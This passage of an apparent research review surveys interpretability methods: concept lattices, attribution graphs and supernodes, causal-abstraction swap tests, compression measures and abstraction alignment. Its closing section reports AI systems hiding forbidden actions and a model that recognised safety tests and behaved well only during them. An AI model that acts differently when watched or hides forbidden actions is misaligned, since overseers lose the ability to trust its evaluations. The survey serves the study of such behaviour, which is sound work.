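A formal concept is a set of objects together with a set of attributes. The attributes must be all those that the objects share, and the objects must be all those that have these attributes. To find one, start with the banana. Its attributes are food and fruit. The objects with both are the banana and the green apple, and these two share nothing else, so the search stops. Repeating this for every set of objects gives four formal concepts:

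| Objects | Shared attributes |
|---|---|
| green apple, banana, leek, carrot | food |
| green apple, banana | food, fruit |
| green apple, leek | food, green |
| green apple | food, fruit, green |

One formal concept is above another if it includes all of the other's objects. The first row is at the top, the second and third are side by side below it, and the last is below both. They form a lattice, in which the green apple has two parents, fruit and green food. The banana doesn't have a formal concept of its own because nothing in this table distinguishes it from fruit in general, but adding the attribute "yellow" would create one.

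Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues use such lattices to train image classifiers in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026). The objects are the classes, and the general attributes come from earlier layers of the network than the specific ones. To choose the layers, they cluster the network's activations and calculate the average number of classes in each cluster. They then match each chosen layer to a level of the lattice where formal concepts cover a similar number of classes. Each stage also narrows the possible answers. For example, whiskers and fur might leave cat, dog, lion and tiger, and "domesticated" might then leave cat and dog.

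On 100 ImageNet classes, this model reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for a plain bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, another image dataset with 100 classes, it reached 79.5%, compared with 76.6% for the plain bottleneck. But a simpler version that put all the lattice's attribute layers at the end of the network reached 82.4% on the same dataset. Spreading concepts across the network made its intermediate activations separate the classes more cleanly, but it didn't always give the best accuracy.

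The stages also show where to intervene. If the model confuses a dog with an elephant, the mistake probably involves a general attribute, while confusing a dog with a cat calls for a more specific correction. Vemuri and colleagues find the stage at which the true class drops out of the possible answers, and change the attributes there. In four random samples of misclassified ImageNet images, this corrected more mistakes than changing attributes only at the last stage. The test used the true class to find the stage, so a person intervening this way would have to know the right answer, or at least recognise that the possible answers at some stage are wrong.

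Lattices can grow very large. The 50 animals and 85 attributes in AwA2 produce 64,315 formal concepts on 26 levels. Computing them takes about 37 seconds, but the resulting lattice is too big for a person to read. The main experiments therefore use just two levels and combine all the attributes at each one. This makes training manageable, but the classifier no longer has a separate unit for each formal concept and loses much of the lattice's structure.

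### Where the hierarchy comes from

The models differ in what they arrange into a hierarchy and in where the hierarchy comes from. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) takes parent and child concepts from an existing classification and represents each child by its difference from its parent. If the data has no classification, it constructs one automatically.

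| Model | What it arranges | Source of the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse-to-fine bottleneck | Attributes under class names | Lists of attributes for each class |
| Concept Flow Model | Classes | Clusters of image embeddings |
| HiCEM and Deep-HiCEM | Concepts | General labels and SAE features |
| Hyperbolic bottleneck | Concepts | Positions in an existing embedding space |
| HIL-CBM | Classes, with concepts for each level | GPT-4, or the dataset's own groups |
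| Formal concept lattice | Sets of classes and attributes | A table of attributes for each class |
| *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit* | Concepts | An existing or automatically constructed classification |

Human labels and existing classifications give familiar concepts, but these may not match visible differences between images. Clusters of embeddings reflect what an image model can distinguish, including its mistakes. Language models produce sensible names with little effort, but they can group classes without having seen the images. A lattice's table fully determines its structure, so its quality depends on the table's entries. If the table omitted that green apples are green, they would no longer have "green food" as a parent. People provided the attributes for AwA2, but GPT-3 provided them for the other two datasets, so the lattices for those two also depend on a language model.

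Vemuri and colleagues compared two of these sources by asking GPT-4 to build a two-level hierarchy from the same tables. Accuracy was nearly the same. On the ImageNet classes, accuracy was 91.9% with the lattice and 91.5% with GPT-4's hierarchy, but GPT-4's hierarchy did slightly better on the other two datasets.

The larger difference appeared when they switched off a random 1% of the attributes. On the ImageNet classes, accuracy fell to 60.6% with the lattice but only to 89.2% with GPT-4's hierarchy. Vemuri and colleagues take the small fall as evidence of leakage, since a classifier that relies on its concepts should lose accuracy when some are missing. But a classifier could also rely on its concepts and stay accurate without a few of them because the others provide overlapping evidence. The lattice model's fall of 31 points after losing about seven of 700 attributes could equally mean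 that it is fragile. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing whether correcting attributes improves accuracy and corrupting them reduces it, as *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* does for flat bottlenecks.

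## Grouping the steps behind one output

A hierarchy of concepts describes what a model can represent. Explaining a particular answer also requires knowing which parts of the input and which internal steps produced it. A full account is too long to read, so researchers group its parts. Early methods grouped the words or pixels of the input, while newer ones group features inside the network.

### Merging words into phrases

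Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). It explains a prediction by merging words into phrases, or pixels into patches, and scoring each group. To score a group, ACD splits every layer's output into β, the part due to the group, and γ, the part due to everything else. At a ReLU, the split is

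new β = ReLU(β)

new γ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

For example, suppose a unit in a network that judges film reviews gets +2 from "good" and −3 from "not". The unit outputs ReLU(2) = 2 for "good" alone, ReLU(−3) = 0 for "not" alone, and ReLU(−1) = 0 for "not good". In the fruit and vegetable tree, each group's contribution was the sum of its members' contributions, but here the words interact, so the output for the phrase is 2 less than the sum of the outputs for its words.

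ACD builds its tree from the bottom up:

1. Score every word separately and put the words in a queue, highest first.
2. Take the top group from the queue, along with any that rank nearly as high, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word and put the results in the queue. Rank each one by how much the extra word changed the score.
4. Repeat until the tree covers the sentence.

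In Singh and colleagues' illustration, "very" and "good" first merge into a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" then makes the phrase negative. Scores for single words would show "good" as positive but would not explain why the model's prediction is negative.

The tree can also show where a prediction goes wrong. In one review that a network misjudged, ACD correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase about failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became wrongly positive only when ACD merged the two phrases.

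Singh and colleagues tested ACD on 11 graduate students who had taken a machine learning class. The students saw explanations from two networks and tried to pick the more accurate one. The researchers had weakened the other by randomising some of its weights. Each student made 36 choices, covering four explanation methods and three datasets. On film reviews, ACD did significantly better than two older methods, but not than the same scores without the tree. On ImageNet, only ACD did better than guessing, though its lead over the other methods was not significant (p-values from 0.07 to 0.15).

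The students also ranked ACD highest for trust on film reviews and ImageNet, and these differences were significant. But they saw only correct predictions from the better network, so the rankings don't show whether ACD would also increase their trust in wrong predictions.

### From a prompt to a graph

ACD shows which words matter together but not what the network computes from them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trace those intermediate steps. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output.

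An SAE describes activations but not how features in one layer lead to features in the next. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates part of the model's computation. Each layer of a language model typically contains attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The transcoder's features replace the MLPs. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer.

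The imitation is far from perfect. For a small 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To explain a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back as an "error" node. They also fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

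effect of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a Dallas feature fires at 4 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to the Texas feature's score. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers remove the nodes with the least influence on the output, and measure the cost with a completeness score. This is roughly the share of the important inputs to the graph's nodes that the remaining features account for. One prompt gave these results at four settings:

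| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing a graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses little, but reducing it from 55 to 27 loses much more. Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes after this step, so people also group the nodes that remain.

### What a supernode leaves out

The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A simplified graph has supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The model first identifies the state, which the prompt never names, and then its capital. *MicroLens* (2026) describes the test of this explanation, in which replacing the internal "Texas" with "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento".

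Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand, and the right grouping depends on the prompt. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers treat the three as one supernode. In a prompt about the meaning of "digital", the same merge might hide differences that affect the answer. These groups therefore differ from parents in a concept hierarchy, which should cover their children on every input.

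The researchers generally want a supernode's members to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by decoder direction or by links in the graph, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. They left readers to judge whether the groups make sense. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their final diagrams explain, because the diagrams deliberately omit necessary but unsurprising parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

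Merging features into a supernode can create a path that the model doesn't have. Suppose "Dallas" activates one Texas feature, which promotes only the names of states, and "state" activates another, which promotes "Austin". Merging the two into a single "Texas" supernode produces a diagram with a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", although neither feature connects "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppressing "Dallas" would weaken the supernode, and suppressing the supernode would weaken "Austin", so both steps would pass if tested separately. Detecting the false path requires checking whether the features that "Dallas" activates are the ones that promote "Austin".

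A cross-layer transcoder merges some steps before anyone groups features into supernodes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from separate transcoders for each layer contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it hides Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthen each other along the way.

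Merging a concept's occurrences at different places in the model into a single box can also hide differences in what they do. When *MicroLens* repeated the Dallas experiment in Gemma-3-4B, replacing "Texas" with "California" at the word "Dallas" again produced "Sacramento". The same replacement elsewhere in the model produced the name of a state instead of a capital.

### Steering a whole group

To test a supernode, Ameisen and colleagues change all its features together in the original model and see whether the rest of the graph responds as predicted. They usually multiply each feature's strength by −1, so a strength of 4 becomes −4. If the group acts as a unit, the nodes that depend on it should weaken, while unrelated nodes should change little.

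For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from features for Jordan and another from features for sport. Suppressing either group greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected for parallel paths.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One calculates the last digit, while others estimate the size of the result. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the right tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The test supports the division into paths better than it supports this explanation of the last digit.

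Steering a group as a whole doesn't show that all its members are necessary. If one feature produces the entire effect and nine others do nothing, the group of ten still passes the test. Testing parts of the group separately would reveal this. The tests also kept attention patterns fixed, so they don't measure any effect the change would have had on attention.

### Grouping by causes and effects

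Annotating one graph by hand can take an hour or two, so later work automates the grouping. *ADAG* gives each feature an attribution profile made of two lists: how much each input token contributed to the feature, and how much the feature contributed to each likely output token. The method compares features by the cosine similarity of each list, replaces negative similarities with zero, and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

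similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the similarity of the inputs and b is the similarity of the outputs. If both are 0.9, the result is 0.9. If a is 0.9 but b is only 0.1, the result is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If the features push the output in opposite directions, b and the result are both 0. This discourages merging features whose effects cancel out, as apple and pear do within "fruit". The method then averages the results over prompts and uses these averages to sort the features into clusters. The researchers choose the number of clusters.

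The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the model's own neurons as features. On prompts about state capitals, with 64 clusters, almost no pairs of features within a cluster had fully opposing effects, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But this measure misses pairs that oppose each other on most output tokens but not all. The clusters also overlapped a lot. Their silhouette score, which compares similarity within clusters to similarity between them, was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

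The clusters for the Dallas prompt include recognisable steps, and steering them had sensible effects. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster that promotes the names of capitals made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, as if the model had stopped after the first step. Most other clusters had little effect on their own.

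*ADAG* also uses language models to write the labels. Another model predicts the cluster's profile from its label, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On eight hand-made groups, the automatic labels scored about the same as an expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The automatic labels had an advantage, since each was the best-scoring of 20 attempts.

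A high-scoring label can still give the wrong idea of what changing the cluster does. The researchers studied a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. They sorted neurons from more than 150 variants of the prompt into 20 clusters, then steered clusters on the original prompt and collected 50 replies for each setting. Without steering, 28% of replies were harmful.

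| Label | Neurons | Harmful replies when switched off | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first cluster behaves as its label suggests, and the second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt. But switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice instead of increasing it, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it. The label "medication safety deflection" had seemed right because, across the prompt variants, harmful replies were less common when this cluster was more active. The mismatch may arise because the labels describe effects on the first token of the reply, while the steering test measured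 harmful advice in whole replies.

### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes four or five probes such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles. Some features respond to one word, some to related words, and some to much of the text without favouring any one word. The fourth kind, "say X" features, respond to small words just before X. For example, one feature fires on "is" in the original prompt. In the probes it also fires on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules label it "say capital" rather than a feature for the word "is". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

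The four roles are a coarse description. When the researchers clustered about 8,000 features by the same measurements, the best number of groups ranged from 8 to 13, depending on the method. The features that the rules assigned to single words formed two separate populations.

To test the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo swap entities in Gemma-2-2B. They suppress the groups for one state, strengthen the groups for another, and check whether the model names the second state's capital. This is a stricter test than suppression alone because it requires a specific new answer. They compare each swap with one that uses random features, with the same number from each layer. They also compare it with one that uses the most influential features in the graph, added until their total influence matches that of the labelled groups.

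| Task | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

In three of the four tasks, the random features reduced the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended new one. So with changes this strong, a fall in the original answer is poor evidence that a group means what its label suggests.

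The success rates for labelled groups count a swap as successful if any of several attempts worked. For each swap, the researchers tried all seven combinations of three groups (city, state and capital) and adjusted the strength if the swap failed. The comparisons also got several attempts, so the advantage over them is real, but someone who had to choose the settings in advance would succeed less often. For state capitals, the best single combination was state plus capital, which worked in 43.6% of swaps at the default strength.

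Adding the city group to that combination reduced success to 31.5%. For books, adding the character group to the book and author groups reduced success from 66.7% to 5.6%. The city and character features mainly represent what the model reads, while the others help produce the answer. Merging all the Texas features into one group would therefore simplify the diagram but make steering less effective.

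Only the Dallas graph had a human grouping for comparison. People had placed 21 features in five supernodes, while the automatic method placed 458 features in eight. Birardi and Paulo used each grouping to try to change the answers for the other 49 states to "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human groups. But using the human groups meant strengthening only four features on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups, so most of the features in the automatic groups may be unnecessary for this task. When they kept the human selection of features but shuffled the labels, it worked for no states.

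Large groups are sometimes needed, though. In swaps meant to make the model name Facebook's founder, strengthening all 67 features in the target groups sometimes worked, but strengthening only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features never did, at any strength tried.

Some failures show that a label was too broad. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. The "Kansas" features apparently represented Kansas cities in general, and changing the strength of the swap could not fix this.

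### Labels from a language model

The simplest approach is to give a language model descriptions of the features and ask it to group them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried this with GPT-5 mini on graphs from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. It groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, then merges or removes groups that don't help explain the output. Processing a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05, and one with about 585 costs about $0.60.

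Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a summary of a group and picked which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It was right 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic method, which groups features with similar descriptions. People may group features for other reasons, such as a shared effect on the output. A second test used the texts that activate the features instead of their descriptions, and the scores were almost equal, at 81.8% and 81.7%.

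On 100 questions like the Dallas one, about US states and other countries, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. It missed features that were present in two of the others, and in the third the pruned graph contained none. GPT-5 mini also saw the prompt and the likely answers, so it could have worked out from them that "Texas" was the missing step. But as expected, switching the groups off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it.

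The method depends on features having clear descriptions. When Patel and colleagues used the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, GPT-5 mini placed 22% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. In one example, the group for Vermont disappeared.

A more serious problem appeared in arithmetic. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described a step in the calculation. About 65% of the names referred to visible symbols, such as "plus sign", and 29% described the output as a number. None of the example graphs had a group for carrying a digit or estimating the size of the sum. Yet the groups scored well on the same automatic tests, with 87% for picking out the right feature (10% by chance) and 70% for picking out the right texts (50% by chance).

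These tests measure whether a group's members belong together, as features that respond to digits do, but not whether the group explains how the model adds. Ameisen and colleagues found the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add by plotting when each feature fired across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Five sample texts can't show that a feature responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so a label based on them is likely to be "digits". The method also ignores a feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its links to other features. Some of the difference may come from the models, since Gemma-2-2B is small and may not add in the same way as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

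## Deciding whether a coarse account is good enough

GPT-5 mini's groups for addition passed their tests without explaining how the model adds. To judge a coarse account, we have to decide what it should get right. We might want it to predict what happens when someone changes the model's internal state, describe activations briefly, or match the categories people use. Researchers have a measure for each, and an account can do well on one and badly on another.

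### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c. We can test this claim using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple account matches a detailed system. We first run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the part of the activation that supposedly holds a + b, which should be 9. We then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace that part with the recorded one. The network would normally answer 6, but if the account is right, it should now answer 9 + 3 = 12.

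One swap isn't much evidence. If the recorded part actually held b + c, it would bring 11 into the second run, and the answer would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. Recording from 4, 5 and 9 instead would separate the two accounts, since the first still predicts 12 and the second predicts 1 + 14 = 15. Researchers therefore make many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes as how often the network and the account produce the same output:

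IIA = (swaps where the network gives the predicted answer) / (all swaps)

Like Birardi and Paulo's swaps of one answer for another, this is a stricter test than suppressing a supernode.

A coarse account can be good enough even if it leaves out a lot. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a small network that takes two pairs of numbers and decides whether the numbers match in both pairs or in neither. Two of its units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so they output 2 and 0 for the pair (5, 3), 0 and 2 for (3, 5), and 0 and 0 for (4, 4). The coarse account replaces both units with one yes-or-no variable, "the first pair is equal", which is true when the units' outputs are equal. This variable doesn't record which number is larger, but the right answer never depends on that.

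Swaps can show that an account is wrong, but not which of several correct accounts to prefer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so a complete copy of the network's steps always passes the swap test.

### Mappings that fit anything

In a trained network, a variable like a + b rarely has its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore look for new coordinates in which one part of the activation holds the variable. In distributed alignment search, they train the mapping to these coordinates until swaps give the predicted answers. Geiger and colleagues report that no set of neurons in a network trained on the pairs task matched the account, but rotating a layer's coordinates was enough to find a match.

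*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any account of a task fits any network that solves it, which makes the test meaningless. The proof requires fairly mild conditions, mainly that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that the network is large enough. Roughly speaking, the mapping can identify the input from the activations, compute what the account predicts, and select an activation that produces that answer. The addition network would then pass the test for both "a + b first" and "b + c first", whatever it actually does.

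The proof assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also included networks that can't. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Complex mappings reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do this task. Linear mappings came close to 100% only on trained models. But a mapping that exists in theory can be hard to find. On the pairs task, even complex mappings scored only about 50% for an account in which the network simply copies its first input.

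Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but argue that a good explanation must also predict new cases. If a child has learned what "same" means by comparing pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Similarly, a mapping trained on some inputs should work on other kinds. They cite research in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in another currency. The two sides partly agree, since Sutter and colleagues also note that their proof doesn't guarantee that a mapping works on unseen inputs.

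Another response is to allow only linear mappings, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* does. This could miss variables that a model stores nonlinearly, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

Linear mappings can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so swapping in "no carry" from the second sum should change 91 to 81. A simplified example shows how a model could pass without using such a variable. Let the activation be two numbers, x and y. The first is 1 if the sum needs a carry and −1 if not, but no later step reads it. The second is normally 0, and each unit of it adds 10 to the answer. A linear mapping can use the coordinates

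u = x

v = y − x/2

For 27 + 64, u is 1 and v is −0.5. If we replace u with −1, its value in the other sum, and keep v, translating back gives y = v + u/2 = −1, so the answer drops by 10 to 81. The prediction comes true only because the mapping linked y, which controls the answer, to x, which has no effect.

This pattern appeared in the real model. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer by 10. The two directions were not perpendicular for a feature the model should really use, whether a subject is singular or plural. Removing the two-dimensional part that contained the supposed carry variable reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this isn't conclusive, but it makes the carry explanation doubtful. Under the same kind of mapping, another model even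 appeared to follow a rule that female subjects take plural verbs. A high IIA is therefore more convincing when removing the variable also makes the model fail.

### Counting the bits

Since swaps can't choose between correct accounts, one option is to prefer the shortest. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. The message has to name each active feature and give its strength, which takes at most about

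bits = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the dictionary size and B is the number of bits per strength. Doubling the dictionary makes each name one bit longer, so it shortens the message only if the SAE then needs fewer features.

For example, let B be 7. In a dictionary of 1,024 features, a name takes 10 bits, so each active feature takes 17 bits and 20 of them take 340. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a name takes 14 bits, so each active feature takes 21. The larger dictionary gives a shorter message only if it reaches the same accuracy with 16 or fewer active features.

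Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a public SAE for GPT-2 with two extremes:

| What the message contains | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 65 active features out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| All 768 numbers of the activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One feature out of a list with an entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row. That equals 7 × 1,999, so it seems to have multiplied the two terms where its formula adds them. The SAE still has the shortest message, but the comparison favours it, because its reconstruction misses 7% of the variance. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary once, which would be impossibly large in the last row.

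To see which level of detail this measure selects, they trained SAEs of various sizes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The shortest message came from a medium-sized dictionary whose features looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. Features in narrower dictionaries looked like small fragments, and those in wider ones like whole digits. Strokes seem a sensible level for describing digits, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment on a language model. The best size also depends on how much error one allows, so there may be no single correct dictionary size.

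Counting bits can also favour hierarchies. If a feature fires on a share p of inputs, reporting whether it is on takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Take the earlier data, in which 10% of inputs contain fruit and 2% contain apples, and ignore the features' strengths:

| Features in the message | Active features per input | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "Apple" and "fruit except apple" | 0.10 | 0.544 |
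| "Fruit" and "apple", reported separately | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| "Fruit", then "apple" only if fruit is on | 0.12 | 0.541 |

The sparsity penalty favours the first row, where absorption has happened. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a message using the parent–child link, as in the last row, is always shorter than the message for the first row. Here the saving is less than half a percent, and it disappears if the message ignores the link. The saving is larger for common concepts. For example, if half of all inputs contained fruit, and half of those were apples, the first row would take 1.62 bits and the last 1.50. Description length is therefore a reason to build links into a dictionary, but only a weak reason to keep rare general concepts.

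Geiger and colleagues argue that short, general accounts are more likely to predict new cases, and cite work from 2025 that relates compression to the presence of causal variables. But a short description of an activation can include features that the model never uses, so even a short account's predictions need to be tested.

### Finding the level where uncertainty disappears

The third approach compares a model's answers with a hierarchy that people made. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, assign the model's probabilities to the specific concepts and add them up towards the top. At each level they compute the entropy, which is 0 if one concept has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out:

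entropy = −(sum of v log₂ v)

abstraction match = (entropy at the lower level) − (entropy at the higher level)

Here v is the probability of each concept at that level. Consider two pictures:

| Model's probabilities | Entropy among specific foods | Entropy between fruit and vegetable | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple 0.5, pear 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| apple 0.5, carrot 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the first picture, the model is uncertain only about the kind of fruit. For the second, its uncertainty disappears only at "food", so "fruit" would be a misleading summary. As with contributions, a concept with two parents on the same level would be counted twice.

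Boggust and colleagues examined an image classifier for CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, combining these classes into the group "people" removed 74% of the model's uncertainty. But most of the model's mistakes across the dataset were not confusions within a group. The model was confident of a class, or at least of its group, on nearly half of all images, and these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Half of the mistakes came from images where its prediction was split among at least four unrelated concepts.

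A poor match can also result from the choice of hierarchy. The classifier confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which look similar in small pictures, but CIFAR-100 groups sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals. Whether this confusion counts as a fault depends on whether the user cares about biology or appearance.

For language models, the researchers mapped possible answers about occupations and places to WordNet. One model predicted that a musician called Push Button was a photographer, when the expected answer was "composer". All of the model's probability was on kinds of artist, so "artist" would have been a correct and confident answer, but a benchmark that accepts only a few words would count the model's response as wrong. One of the three language model experts in the study suggested having models give the most specific answer that passes a confidence threshold.

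The choice of words to compare also changed how specific the models seemed. When the test compared one specific word with one general word, BERT-large preferred the specific one in 42% to 72% of cases, depending on the task. Its preference for the specific side rose to between 82% and nearly 100% when the test compared all the words at or below the specific word in the hierarchy with all those above it.

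A third case study applied the method to the labels in a dataset, with no model involved. Four experts in medical coding examined hospital records from the MIMIC-III collection, using a standard hierarchy of about 21,000 disease and procedure codes. They found many "unspecified" codes where good practice calls for precise ones, and few codes for pregnancy and childbirth. A model trained on these records could learn to give vague answers even when the notes contain the details.

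The method needs an existing hierarchy, and the seven experts who tried it did not compare it to other methods. It also depends on the model's uncertainty, so, as Boggust and colleagues note, it reveals little about answers that are confident and correct. It would also miss a confident mistake, since the entropy is low at every level. The method doesn't examine how the model reached its answer, and a model could spread its probability among fruits for reasons unrelated to fruit.

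### Complete mechanisms or useful summaries

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account of a model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from that goal. For years the team had mainly tried to decompose models into components and describe how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, and on describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

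Part of the reason is urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

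Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems and checking the results empirically. One of its examples is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to the paper, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a single direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda says in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that such cases influenced his thinking.

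This is good evidence that a very coarse account can be useful. The researchers only needed to know which direction to remove, not how the model recognises tests. But they had to suspect test recognition before they could look for it. Removing the direction also only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could differ from 8%. A partial account can reveal a problem that someone thought to check for, but it is much weaker evidence that no other problem exists.

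*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the detailed approach and proposes measuring progress with increasingly strict tests, such as whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests that supporters of this approach can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. The carry-one result supports using stricter tests, since an account that passed the usual swap test probably described nothing the model used, though critics could take the zero scores as a reason to give up.

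A finding from October 2026 has made some researchers more hopeful about detailed accounts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* discusses work by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues that neurons are far easier to understand than most researchers thought. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "neuron poles", and estimates, in preliminary work, that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. If that holds up, researchers may not need a large learned dictionary to find readable units.

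Mowshowitz considers the work important but rejects the conclusion that interpretability is nearly solved. Some of the excitement came from comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%, which measured something different. Even if most neurons have one clear function, researchers would still have to work out how many of them combine to produce an answer. To make that account readable, they would need to group neurons and test the groups with swaps and removals, as they would any other groups.

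## What people gain from coarse and detailed explanations

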